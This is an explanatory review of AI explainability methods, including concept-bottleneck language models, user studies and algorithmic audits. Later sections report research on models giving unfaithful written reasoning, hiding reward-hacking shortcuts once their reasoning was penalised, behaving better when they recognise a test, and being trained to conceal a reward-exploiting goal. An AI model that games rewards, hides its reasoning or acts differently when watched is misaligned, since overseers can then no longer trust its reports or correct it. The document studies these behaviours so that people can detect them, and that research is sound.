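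A group of 166 online participants saw six reviews, each with both a highlighting and a narrative explanation, and compared the two on a scale from −2 (strong preference for highlighting) to +2 (strong preference for the narrative). On average, they preferred the narratives on every measure: 1.33 for satisfaction, 1.31 for ease of understanding, 1.22 for trust, 1.20 for help with the decision, 1.04 for persuasiveness and 0.83 for requiring less mental effort. Many participants found the highlighting arbitrary, although a few liked its speed. Some thought the narratives were too long and suggested combining a shorter text with a few highlights.

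This is clear evidence of what people preferred, but much weaker evidence that designing with users helps. Nobody saw a ChatGPT explanation written without the cues from the interviews, so people may simply prefer sentences to coloured words. Including a third explanation, written by ChatGPT from an ordinary prompt, would have shown whether the interviews added anything.

The six measures also overlapped heavily. Satisfaction and ease of understanding had a correlation of 0.99, so people were probably answering most of the questions with their general opinion. Participants said the narratives helped them decide, but the researchers did not measure whether participants became better at spotting fake reviews. ChatGPT had labelled all the reviews correctly, so the experiment could not show whether its narratives would persuade people to accept a wrong label.

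One example suggests that the narratives might mislead people. In it, one reason given for judging a review of a children's product fake was a supposed contradiction, that the writer had bought the product for a daughter's Christmas present and for a son's birthday. But a parent could easily buy one for each child. The written arguments in Bansal and colleagues' law school experiment tended to mislead people in the same way.

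### When people prefer the less faithful account

Naveed and colleagues designed their prompt to produce reasons that matched how people judge reviews, not to reproduce the classifier's own logic, and they did not test whether the narratives were faithful to that logic. ChatGPT may have based its labels on patterns that no shopper would think of, then justified them with cues from the list.

Naveed and colleagues describe this problem as a dilemma. Word highlighting may reflect the model's calculation but mean nothing to the user, while a narrative may make sense to the user but have an uncertain connection to the calculation. They argue that faithfulness to the calculation is neither necessary nor sufficient for helping people make sense of a decision. They say an explanation should instead make the model's decision possible to check and connect it to evidence that people can judge for themselves,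 and they recommend testing for both.

Moshkovitz and colleagues put more weight on faithfulness. They say any explanation presented as reflecting a model must be consistent with what the model does, but they allow an exception for people who only want to know whether to rely on a particular output.

An unfaithful narrative matters less when people can check it. A shopper can read the review on the screen and decide whether its praise really is vague, so the narrative may be useful as a second opinion on the review even if it is wrong about the classifier. A refused loan applicant can't check the narrative, and may pay off debts that played no part in the decision. A plausible but unfaithful narrative is even less useful to an auditor who wants to know whether a lender's network uses postcodes.

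Building explanations around what people already believe can also reinforce their mistakes. One of Naveed and colleagues' interviewees had thought fake reviews were long and polished, then learned from the correct labels that this was often wrong. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, researchers showed several kinds of AI explanation to staff who treat heart disease. Many liked SHAP, and many said its explanations matched their clinical experience. One clinician said the top-ranked blood test was the one they "would have guessed at first glance".

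That match is reassuring if the model is sound, but a faithful explanation of a faulty model should sometimes look wrong to an expert, as the asthma curve did in the pneumonia case. If a hospital asked doctors to choose between two explanations of that model, the doctors might well prefer one that left out asthma, and the hospital would then be less likely to notice the fault.

Companies also have a commercial reason to avoid odd-looking explanations. In the 2020 interviews, designers told Liao and colleagues that showing a system's reasoning could put some users off the product by exposing logic they considered wrong or outdated. One designer called such a product a "victim of trying to be too transparent".

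Constraining the model could reduce the conflict. Naveed and colleagues took some inspiration from concept bottlenecks, but nothing forced ChatGPT to base its label on the cues. A developer could instead train a network to detect cues such as contradictions and one-sided praise, then have a simple model classify each review from those cues alone. The explanation would then use shoppers' own terms and, apart from any leakage, describe how the model calculated its label. The model's accuracy would show how well people's cues identify fakes, and it might be poor, since the interviewees knew that their cues sometimes misled them.

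### What clinicians' ratings leave out

A good test would give some clinicians a standard explanation and others one designed with their colleagues, then compare their decisions, including on cases where the AI is wrong. Many studies only collect clinicians' opinions. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, 12 cardiologists read reports that combined SHAP values with text from a language model. Eleven agreed that the reports increased their trust, and nine would have been comfortable using the system to help with diagnosis. In *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery*, five clinicians at one institution rated SHAP explanations, and the average score for each question was between 3.6 and 4.6. The paper warns that this is not evidence of clinical benefit.

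Using explanations at work doesn't prove that people understand them either. *Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling* describes a tool that plans nurses' shifts and explains its choices with SHAP. After an hour's training, 82 of 156 nurses regularly looked at the explanations, and those who looked more often tended to be more satisfied. But the paper reports no test of whether they read the explanations correctly. Satisfied nurses may also have been more willing to look.

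None of these three studies compared a user-designed explanation with a standard one. But the interviews with heart specialists showed how consultation can improve a standard explanation. One clinician did not know what a SHAP value was, and several found the axis labels unclear until someone explained them. Participants also asked for the chart to show the normal range of each measurement. A developer could easily make that change without making the explanation less faithful.

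### How rare testing with users is

Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to survey 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Researchers proposed a new method in 77% of the papers, reported some test of faithfulness in 56%, and included a study with users in only 11%, or about 68 papers.

Moshkovitz and colleagues checked 25 of the language model's answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them, so the true share of papers with user studies could be noticeably higher or lower. They also left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common, so the survey describes the people who invent explanation methods better than it describes everyone who studies those methods.

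Their survey of 34 researchers and practitioners suggests that testing is also rare in applied projects. Only 11.8% had run a user study in the project they described. Respondents mostly chose a method because it was easy to use or well documented (52.9%) or popular (47.1%), while 29.4% mentioned solid research behind it.

About three-quarters had found explanations at least moderately helpful, yet 44.1% said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality. The same share had trouble explaining the results to end users, and 38.2% had difficulty fitting explanations into people's work. People who can't tell a good explanation from a bad one are poorly placed to judge how much it helped. Some of the reported benefits may still be real, particularly for developers who were debugging a model and could see whether it improved.

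### Cost, participants and unhelpful requests

Product teams often think they don't have time to consult users. The designers in the 2020 interviews said teams facing a release date were reluctant to spend time on explanations. More explanation can also get in users' way. One designer said doctors cared most about not having their workflow interrupted.

The early steps take fairly little time, however. The nine interviews for the hospital tool took at most nine hours, plus the time to analyse them, while labelling images for a concept model can take hundreds of hours. Testing whether people make better decisions takes more effort, because it needs many participants and realistic cases. Moshkovitz and colleagues suggest running such a test to check whether an easily computed measure, such as an explanation's length or stability, predicts how well people do a particular task. If it does, developers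 can use the measure for routine comparisons and keep the full test for important decisions.

When a team can't reach its users, Liao and colleagues suggest using the question bank as a checklist. This is better than guessing, but the bank came from what designers said about their users and from a list of what existing methods could answer, so it may miss questions that users of a new tool would ask straight away.

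The people teams consult are often unusual. All ten of Naveed and colleagues' interviewees had a university degree, and seven worked or studied in computing-related fields. In the hospital project, four of the nine participants came from the technology company. One of these four, who had a lot of experience with AI, asked twelve of the 54 questions. One way Liao and colleagues suggest setting priorities is to count the questions in each category, which would give the most influence to people who ask the most questions. A team could avoid this by counting how many people asked each kind of question.

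Users may also ask for things that don't help them, since explanations people rate highly often fail to improve their decisions. For this reason, Moshkovitz and colleagues want studies to measure how well people do a task, not whether they find an explanation plausible or satisfying. A few researchers have used people's measured performance to choose between models during training.

Other requests are sensible, but an explanation can't meet them. The participant in the hospital project asked whether she could adjust a patient's care to lower the risk. The question guide lists this under "how to be that" and suggests a counterfactual, which would show what change in the patient's record would lower the model's prediction, but not which treatment would help. For example, adding asthma to a patient's record would have lowered the pneumonia model's prediction.

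She also asked what had happened to other patients with the same risk profile. The hospital could answer this from its records without an explanation method, but doctors would still need to consider why those patients had received different care. To find out which treatment works, they would need a clinical trial or a careful causal analysis.

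## Can comprehension be built into large language models?

Loan models and medical classifiers return a number or a label, while a large language model returns text on almost any subject. People also want to know why it wrote what it did. A nurse might ask why a chatbot described a patient's symptoms as harmless, and the chatbot's developer might ask too, to prevent it from happening again.

A language model works with tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each position in a text, many layers of arithmetic turn the surrounding tokens into a list of a few thousand numbers, called the hidden state. A final step turns the hidden state into a probability for every token the model could write. A single number in the hidden state usually means nothing to a person. Researchers can search a finished model's hidden states for meaning, or train a model whose hidden states consist of parts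 people can name.

### Looking inside a finished model

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a finished model's hidden states. If a probe can use those states to classify whether a text describes a medical emergency, the states must contain that information, but the model may not use it. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* cites experiments in which probes found information that models did not use, and others in which probes did well even on networks with random parameters.

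Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, gave language models 400 descriptions of patients, of which 144 contained a hazard such as an overdose. Qwen 2.5 7B, an open model from Alibaba, caught 65 of the hazards (45%). Yet a probe of its hidden states separated hazardous cases from harmless ones with an AUC of 0.982. The researchers conclude that the model's hidden states held almost all the information needed to detect the hazards, but the model did not use it.

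The true gap is probably smaller. A detection rate and an AUC measure different things, and a program counted a hazard as caught only if the model's answer contained certain keywords. The probe may also have learned to recognize where a case came from instead of whether it was hazardous. A doctor wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real messages from patient encounters. A probe that could only tell these two sources apart would have an AUC of about 0.83.

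A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite each of a language model's hidden states as a combination of a few features from a dictionary of thousands. Researchers don't have to choose in advance what to look for, because they name each feature afterwards by looking at the texts in which it is active. In 2024, Anthropic found features in one of its models for the Golden Gate Bridge, emotional states and unsafe behaviour. The method's main weakness is that two autoencoders can learn different dictionaries for the same model if their training starts from different random numbers. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* also cites a 2026 study in which random versions matched fully trained autoencoders on two common tests.

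Basu and colleagues tried to correct Qwen's answers with a sparse autoencoder. They found 3,695 features associated with hazards and set the 20 strongest to the levels typical of hazards the model had caught. None of the model's judgements changed. However, they had trained the autoencoder on only these 400 cases, and it used an average of 1,455 features per token, so it was hardly sparse. Changing random features had no effect either. The result is therefore weak evidence about autoencoders trained on far more text.

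The researchers got better results by calculating the average difference between Qwen's hidden states for caught and missed hazards, then adding a large multiple of it to the hidden state while the model was answering. This corrected 19 of the 79 missed hazards but made the model miss 4 of the 65 it had caught. A smaller multiple corrected 5 and caused 5 new misses. Developers can sometimes use information they find inside a model, but in this test three-quarters of the errors remained.

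Many language models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. This is the easiest kind of explanation to read because it requires no special tools, but the stated reasons may not be the real ones. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues arranged the example questions in a prompt so that the right answer was always (A). Models then chose (A) more often on new questions, but their written reasoning gave other grounds for the choice and almost never mentioned the pattern. Written reasoning can still reveal misbehaviour, since it often describes explicitly what the model is about to do.

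*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* attributes all these weaknesses to ordinary training, which does not ensure that a probe's result, an autoencoder's feature or a model's written explanation reflects the calculation that produced the answer.

### A library of 33,732 concepts

In February 2026, Guide Labs, which published that paper, released Steerling-8B, a language model with about 8 billion parameters. *Steerling-8B* (2026) presents the model as the first that can trace any token it writes to the prompt, to concepts people understand, and to its training data. It is a concept bottleneck model, much larger than those for birds and knee X-rays.

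Such a model needs a list of concepts and training examples labeled with them. No suitable list existed for general text, so Guide Labs built one automatically. It divided 6.6 million documents into 44 million short passages and had a language model tag each passage for features such as topic, purpose and tone. This produced about 14 million different tags. A program then grouped similar tags and discarded incoherent groups. A language model named the remaining groups and helped merge near-duplicates.

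The final library has 33,732 concepts. Almost all are topics, with 38% in science and 8% in medicine, but about 80 describe tone and a few dozen cover references to demographic groups. A smaller model labeled about 11 billion passages of the training text with these concepts. The labels Steerling learned from were fairly loose. Another language model rated the relevance of a sample at 2.94 out of 5 on average, where 3 meant that the concept was moderately present.

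Each label covers a whole passage and doesn't show which words express the concept. During training, Steerling gives the concept a value between 0 and 1 at each token, and the program combines these values into the chance that the concept occurs at least once:

1 − (1 − k₁) × (1 − k₂) × (1 − k₃) × …

With values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 at three tokens, the result is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64. Training pushes this number towards 1 if the passage has the label and towards 0 if it doesn't.

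### An exact sum for every score

Steerling's concept layer sits between the last ordinary layer and the final step. It splits the hidden state into three parts:

hidden state = known concepts + unknown concepts + residual

The known concepts are the 33,732 in the library. The model also has 101,196 unknown concepts, which nobody names in advance. It learns them during training to represent whatever the library doesn't cover. The residual is whatever neither set of concepts represents.

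Each concept has a direction, a list of 4,096 numbers that the model learns. Its part of the hidden state is this direction multiplied by the concept's current value. The final step multiplies the numbers in the hidden state by a set of weights for each token and adds up the results. A token's score is therefore an exact sum:

score = Σ (known value × fit) + Σ (unknown value × fit) + residual's contribution

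Here "fit" measures how well a concept's direction matches the weights for that token.

Suppose the model is completing "The tenant signed the …" and we want to know why it gave "lease" a high score. The numbers below are invented.

| Part of the hidden state | Value × fit | Contribution to "lease" |
|---|---|---|
| Known concept "rental agreements" | 0.62 × 5.0 | 3.1 |
| Known concept "formal tone" | 0.30 × 3.0 | 0.9 |
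| Unknown concepts | – | 1.4 |
| Residual | – | 0.2 |
| Total score | – | 5.6 |

Someone who sets the value of "rental agreements" to zero can predict from the table, without running the model again, that the score for "lease" will fall from 5.6 to 2.5. The change also affects other tokens. Suppose "letter" had a score of 4.6, of which 0.3 came from the same concept. Its score would fall to 4.3. Before the change, "lease" was e^(5.6 − 4.6), or about 2.7, times as likely as "letter", but afterwards "letter" would be e^(4.3 − 2.5), or about 6, times as likely as "lease".

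The concept values are part of the model's calculation, unlike the numbers in a feature attribution, so changing a concept value changes the scores. The prediction is exact for only one step, because once the model has written "letter" instead of "lease", it computes new concept values for the rest of the sentence, and the table can't show what they will be.

The table also doesn't show how the network arrived at 0.62 for "rental agreements". That number comes from 32 layers of arithmetic that are as opaque as those of any other language model. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* acknowledges this, saying that its guarantee covers particular questions about an output and not every part of the network. If the model treated a contract for a car as one for a flat, a user could see the wrong concept in the sum but not the cause of the mistake.

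Steerling can partly trace an output back to the words in the prompt using integrated gradients, a method that needs a baseline to represent missing words. Most language models write from left to right, but Steerling learns by filling in text in which some tokens are hidden. Hidden tokens are therefore common in its training data and provide a meaningful baseline. The limits that Bilodeau and colleagues proved for integrated gradients still apply, so a high score for a word isn't a reliable sign of what a small change to that word would do.

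Steerling traces text to its training data by searching for passages it represents in a similar way. This may help someone check a fact, but it doesn't show that those passages caused the output.

### How much of a prediction can people read?

An exact sum would be of little use if the residual made up most of it. Guide Labs measures the share of each score that comes from concepts, ignoring plus and minus signs:

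(|known| + |unknown|) / (|known| + |unknown| + |residual|)

In the example, the share is (4.0 + 1.4) / 5.6, or about 96%. The measured average for Steerling's base model was 87.6%. Guide Labs also reports that removing the residual from the finished model had only a small effect on several standard tests.

The 87.6% combines known and unknown concepts, so it doesn't measure how much of a prediction comes from concepts with names people can read. If the known concepts in the example had contributed 0.4 instead of 4.0, and the unknown ones 5.0 instead of 1.4, the share would still be 96%. The figure is also high partly because the model is trained to fit the unknown concepts to whatever the known ones leave over.

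*Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) describes the company's earlier design, which had no residual. In later tests on a smaller model, accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending for a passage, levelled off at about 31% without a residual, compared with 36% with one. The researchers kept the residual, even though removing it would have raised the concept share to 100%.

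### What the concept layer costs

To find out whether the concept layer's drawbacks grow with model size, the researchers trained families of small models with and without it. Some generated text from left to right, and others filled in hidden tokens as Steerling does. In both cases, the layer only slightly changed how performance improved with computing power. Ismail and colleagues had earlier called this a "fixed tax". The concept layer accounts for about 89% of the parameters in a model whose ordinary part has 10 million, but only about 4% in Steerling.

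Steerling's loss on new text was 2.72, fairly close to the 2.61 predicted from the small models. The researchers' measures of interpretability also improved with computing power. Larger models detected the known concepts more accurately and sent more of each prediction through concepts.

This evidence covers a narrower range than the paper's "three orders of magnitude" suggests. The computing budgets it lists for the small models with concepts differ by a factor of about 30, and Steerling used about 250 times the largest of those budgets. No second 8-billion-parameter model was trained on the same data without concepts, so what is lost by adding concepts at full size was not measured.

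Guide Labs instead compared Steerling with open models of similar size that other organisations had trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. The table shows average scores on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. The two rows use different tests and slightly different sets of models.

| Version | Steerling-8B | Average of the other models | Steerling's shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
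| Base model | 51.6% | 57.8% | 11% |
| After training to follow instructions | 33.6% | 45.4% | 26% |

The first row matches the company's claim of a roughly 10% gap, but the gap is much wider for the version people would chat with. The other models date from 2023 to early 2025 and are far weaker than the best models of late 2026.

However, some of the gap comes from Steerling's smaller computing budget and from training mistakes unrelated to concepts, so it isn't a clean measure of how much interpretability reduces performance. The training program hid too many tokens late in the main run, and the training text contained little mathematics or code. After a shorter extra run that fixed both problems, Steerling's score on school mathematics problems rose from 14.0% to 44.4%. The paired small models are better evidence of the concept layer's effect on performance, and they suggest that the reduction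 is modest.

### Do the concepts mean anything to people?

Guide Labs tested the names of its concepts on people. For each of 100 concepts, it listed words that occur unusually often in passages marked with that concept. Nine annotators saw the lists without the concept names, named each list they were given, and rated how coherent its words were. They found a recognisable concept in 55% of responses and found the words incoherent in 17%.

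Eight annotators then rated possible names for 34 of these concepts on a scale of 1 to 5, without knowing where each name came from. The library's machine-written names averaged 3.98, compared with 3.50 for names that other annotators had written. Names of related but different concepts scored 2.72 or 2.08, so the annotators weren't approving every plausible name.

This is good evidence that the language model named lists of words at least as well as people did. But the annotators never saw an explanation of anything Steerling had written, and nobody tested whether the explanations help users predict its answers, catch its errors or make better decisions. Separate checks of the trained model relied on machines. In one, a language model rated how well each concept's name matched the tokens whose scores the concept raised most. The average rating was 3.77 out of 5.

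Users may not understand the explanations well. In the experiments on apartment prices, people who saw eight weights predicted the model's output worse than people who saw none. Steerling uses at most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts at a time, so a full explanation of one token can have 160 terms. The company's software adds up contributions over a passage and ranks them, which is easier to read but hides most of the sum.

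*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) argues that users and others affected by a language model should take part at every stage, from choosing its data to releasing it. Steerling's concept library came from patterns in its training text, not from asking what users need to know. A hospital, for example, might want a concept for a nurse's worry about a patient, which a library of general topics could easily lack. The company hopes people will eventually be able to define and extend the concepts themselves.

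### Can people correct the model through its concepts?

A birdwatcher can correct a concept bottleneck model by changing its value for a hooked beak. Guide Labs wanted users to steer Steerling's writing in a similar way, by adding a concept's direction to the hidden state. This didn't work reliably after the main training run. About a third of the less common concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers added their directions. The main training run hadn't included such changes, so the researchers added short phases that trained the model to respond to them.

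The researchers tested steering on 72 concepts. A language model gave the resulting text two scores from 0 to 2, one for how strongly it expressed the concept and one for quality, and the researchers combined the two averages. Steering scored 1.02 before the extra training and 1.15 after it. Describing the concept in the prompt scored 1.16 before the extra training. Steering had no clear advantage over prompting in this test, but it may still be useful when a user's prompt conflicts with what the developer wants.

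Basu and colleagues tried to use the concepts to correct Steerling's medical judgements. In the doctor-written cases, the model had caught 47 hazards and missed 85. For each case, the researchers changed the values of the 20 concepts that differed most between caught and missed hazards of that type. Oddly, switching these concepts off gave one of their best results, correcting 17 missed hazards but making the model miss 25 it had caught. Switching off random concepts corrected 26 and caused 29 new misses.

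The researchers found no evidence that the chosen concepts controlled the model's judgement, but the experiment was a hard test for Steerling. The available version was a base model that hadn't been trained to follow instructions. The researchers also picked concepts by their statistics, whereas a doctor would look for relevant names. Basu and colleagues describe the whole library as medical, although only about one concept in twelve is. The result doesn't contradict the exact sum, which predicts only the effect on the next token's scores. A hospital would care whether a 300-token answer contains a correct warning, which the sum doesn't predict.

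### Making the network itself simpler

Steerling's concept layer adds little overhead because it leaves almost all of the network unconstrained. Researchers at OpenAI tried to make the calculations in the rest of a network readable too. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, their November 2025 paper, describes small language models trained so that most of their parameters are exactly zero. Each unit connects to only a few others, instead of the thousands possible in an ordinary network, so people have a better chance of tracing what it does.

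The researchers gave the models simple tasks involving computer code, such as ending a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could while the model still did the task well, and called what was left a circuit. In the quotation-mark circuit, one part detects that a quotation mark has appeared and another registers whether it is single or double. A later part finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end. These circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those from ordinary models with similar overall performance.

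Unlike Steerling's sum, such a circuit shows how a model gets from its input to its output. But models of this kind need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability. The researchers also had difficulty keeping circuits readable in models with more than tens of millions of non-zero parameters. For now, the method explains small pieces of behaviour in small models. How hard it is to make a language model interpretable therefore depends heavily on how much of its calculation people want to follow.

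### Could a model learn only to look interpretable?

A forum post responding to the release, also titled *Steerling-8B*, argues that training a model to match human labels could make it "appear interpretable" even though the concepts have no real effect on its decisions. The post calls this an example of "The Most Forbidden Technique", meaning training a model on the same signals that people use to monitor it. Such training could improve the signals without changing the model's behaviour.

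*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, which Google published in October 2026, describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who judged the model by its written reasoning would have overestimated the improvement. Google uses this example to explain why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

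Written reasoning is especially vulnerable because a model can take a shortcut without mentioning it. Steerling can't leave a concept out of its sum in this way. If "rental agreements" contributes 3.1 to a score, setting that contribution to zero lowers the score by 3.1, however the model was trained. The concepts therefore do affect each token's score, contrary to the concern raised in the forum post that they might have no effect on the output.

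Even when a model's score is an exact sum of contributions from named concepts, a concept can encode information that its name leaves out, a problem called leakage. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* gives the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. A reader would see the concept's exact contribution to the score but wouldn't know from its name that gender could be part of it.

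In Steerling's training, if one token in a passage about sport has a value of 0.99, the combined chance is at least 0.99 whatever the other tokens' values are. The label then barely constrains those values, so the model can use them to carry other information that helps it predict the text.

As one precaution, the researchers often replaced the model's concept values with the labels, which carry no hidden information, for much of the training. In a small experiment, phasing this out completely during the main run reduced the match between concepts and their names from about 3.7 to 2.6 out of 5. For Steerling, they phased it out only in the later run, and the match held steady at about 3.8. This is reassuring, but the rating covers only the tokens that a concept promotes, not everything its value might encode.

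Another precaution penalises overlap between the known and unknown concepts. If both carry the same information, removing a known concept will leave some of its influence in place. The penalty detects only linear overlap, and even that rose from 1.55 to 2.86 when the company trained Steerling to follow instructions.

*Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reduces leakage in smaller models that classify text and images by adding a penalty for leakage and a more flexible final layer. On one dataset, adding these changes to an existing method cut measured leakage by up to 97% and improved accuracy, but made the model slightly worse at detecting the concepts. Classifiers choose from a short list of labels, so this doesn't show that the changes would work when a model writes free text.

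How developers use the concepts in training also matters. Steerling's training rewards it for recognising what a passage is about, which creates no particular pressure to hide information. Guide Labs suggests that future training could also reward a model for which concepts it uses to decide, which would be closer to Google's mistake. If developers penalised a concept such as "deception", the model might learn to carry the same information in its unknown concepts. The sum would then show that the unknown concepts contributed more, but not what they contained.

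## What do audits and legal rights to an explanation achieve once a system is in use?

Even a readable, thoroughly tested model can have faults that appear only once a bank or hospital uses it, and people outside the development team often find them. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have responded by requiring audits of some systems and giving people a right to an explanation.

### What only use can reveal

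The people a model assesses may differ from those in its training data. Wong and colleagues (2021) tested a sepsis warning model from the medical-records software company Epic on 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. Its AUC was 0.63, although the company had reported 0.76 to 0.83. It missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, yet raised alerts for 18% of all hospital stays. Differences in the patients and in how the start of sepsis was defined may each explain part of the gap.

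Customers also find new uses for a model. ProPublica reported in 2016 that judges were consulting COMPAS scores at sentencing, although Tim Brennan, who helped create COMPAS, had testified that he did not originally design it for that purpose.

Staff also learn to work around a model. In 2013, Berg, Puri and Rocholl published a study of a large European bank that approved loans by a fixed score and rewarded loan officers for how much they lent. When an application fell just short, officers often changed the figures and ran the score again until it passed. Loans that had taken more attempts were more likely to default. Nobody could have predicted this by testing the score on older records, because officers had little reason to change the figures before the score decided who got a loan.

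A model can also do well on average but badly for one group, and nobody will notice unless someone measures that group separately.

### An audit from question to remedy

An audit checks a system's behaviour, records or internals against stated criteria. In the best-known health care example, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial model that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers applied tools of this kind to about 200 million people a year.

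The researchers asked whether Black and white patients with the same risk score were equally sick. They obtained the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, and linked them to diagnoses, laboratory results and costs. The hospital automatically put patients forward for the programme if their score was in the top 3%. At that cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8. If equally sick patients had received equal scores, Black patients would have made up 46.5% of those above the cut-off instead of 17.7%.

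This happened because the developers trained the model to predict medical costs, although they wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs. Care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because Black patients faced more barriers to getting care. The model predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so an audit that compared its predictions with actual costs would have found almost nothing wrong.

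To test this explanation, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the same kind of data, changing only the outcome.

| What the new model predicted | Black patients among the top 3% |
|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% |
| Costs of emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% |
| Number of chronic illnesses needing care that year | 26.7% |

Doctors did little to correct the problem. They saw extra information about patients with scores above the 55th percentile and could recommend those patients for the programme. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random within each band of scores. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health in each band would have raised the figure to 26.9%.

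The researchers then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on its data for 3.7 million patients. Black patients had 48,772 more chronic illnesses than white patients with the same scores. In a trial on existing records, changing the outcome the model predicted to a mixture of health and cost reduced this difference by 84%, to 7,758. Obermeyer and colleagues described plans to put an improved model into use, but did not report that any patient had received different care.

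A readable model would probably not have exposed this fault. The deployed model did not use race as an input, and the curves of an additive model trained on costs would mostly have looked sensible, since older and sicker patients do cost more. The clue was in the description of what the model predicted, but the researchers needed health records to show how much the fault mattered.

### How access limits what auditors find

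Auditors who can only send inputs to a system and read its outputs can still find serious faults. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru gave three companies' face-analysis programs 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from African and European countries. The programs misjudged the sex of up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. The audit could not show why the programs failed, but after the researchers published the companies' names, all three released new versions. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) found that their errors on darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Two companies that the first audit had not covered still misjudged the sex of 22.5% and 31.4% of these women, which suggests that publicity had an effect.

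Obermeyer and colleagues could explain the bias because they had the model's inputs, outputs and objective, and the patients' later outcomes. They point out that outside researchers rarely get this much information and often have to guess at causes.

Auditors who can inspect a model may still lack information about the people it affects. From 2012 to 2023, the Dutch student-finance agency DUO used a risk profile to decide which students to check for wrongly claiming the higher grant for those living away from home. The profile was easy to understand, as it used only a student's type of education, age and distance from their parents' address. Yet it gave higher scores to students with a non-European migration background, because they were more likely to match its criteria.

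DUO did not record migration background, so *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025), which covers more than 250,000 students, tests a program that groups people by their other characteristics and looks for groups with unusually high scores. The program found a pattern that investigators already knew from national statistics. Searching many groups will turn up some differences by chance, so people still have to check the results and judge whether they amount to discrimination. In 2024, the Dutch government set aside about €61 million to repay affected students.

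Developers of language models have the fullest access, since they can examine a model's hidden states. Before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, the model behaved well in simulated situations designed to tempt it into misconduct, but it sometimes wrote that it was probably being tested. Anthropic's researchers found patterns in its hidden states that distinguished artificial test situations from realistic ones. When they suppressed these patterns, the model misbehaved more often in some tests.

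The behavioural tests had therefore made the model look somewhat safer than it was, because part of its good behaviour depended on recognising a test. The effect was limited, and even with the patterns suppressed, the model generally behaved no worse than earlier Claude models. The size of the effect is hard to interpret because suppressing part of a hidden state can have side effects.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., Anthropic, 2025) shows more directly how access matters. The researchers trained a model to seek high ratings by exploiting flaws in the program that scored its answers, and to conceal this aim. They then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's parameters and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model questions, failed. The result is encouraging, but four teams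 and one planted fault are too few to estimate how often such audits work. The experiment also doesn't separate the value of interpretability tools from that of the training data.

### New York City's hiring law

New York City was early to require audits. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has banned employers from using an automated tool to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tool.

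The audit's main figure is the impact ratio, which compares how often the tool selects people from different groups by sex and by race or ethnicity:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / selection rate of the most-selected group

If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool.

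Comparing selection rates doesn't show whether the tool selected the right people. In the health-care audit, about 4.5% of Black patients' scores were above the automatic cut-off, compared with 2.8% of white patients' scores. An auditor using New York's measure would have given white patients a ratio of about 0.63 and concluded that any bias was against white patients. But Black patients were much sicker, so far more of them should have been above the cut-off.

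According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the rules also leave the auditor to decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino built software for these audits, and in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) they list the reliability of the data and the choice of measures among the problems they met. Their company sells auditing services, so they know the work but also have an interest in how cities write such laws.

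Few employers have published audit reports or notices to applicants. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count of 19 audits in the law's first six months. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. By November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues (2025) had found 44 reports, covering 116 audits.

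These numbers don't show how many employers broke the law. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and each employer decides whether its tool does so. An employer with no report on its website might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool doesn't count, or might be ignoring the law. PYMNTS, in *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring*, adds that many employers don't record applicants' race and sex, and that the city mostly waits for complaints. Applicants who don't know that a program rejected them have little reason to complain.

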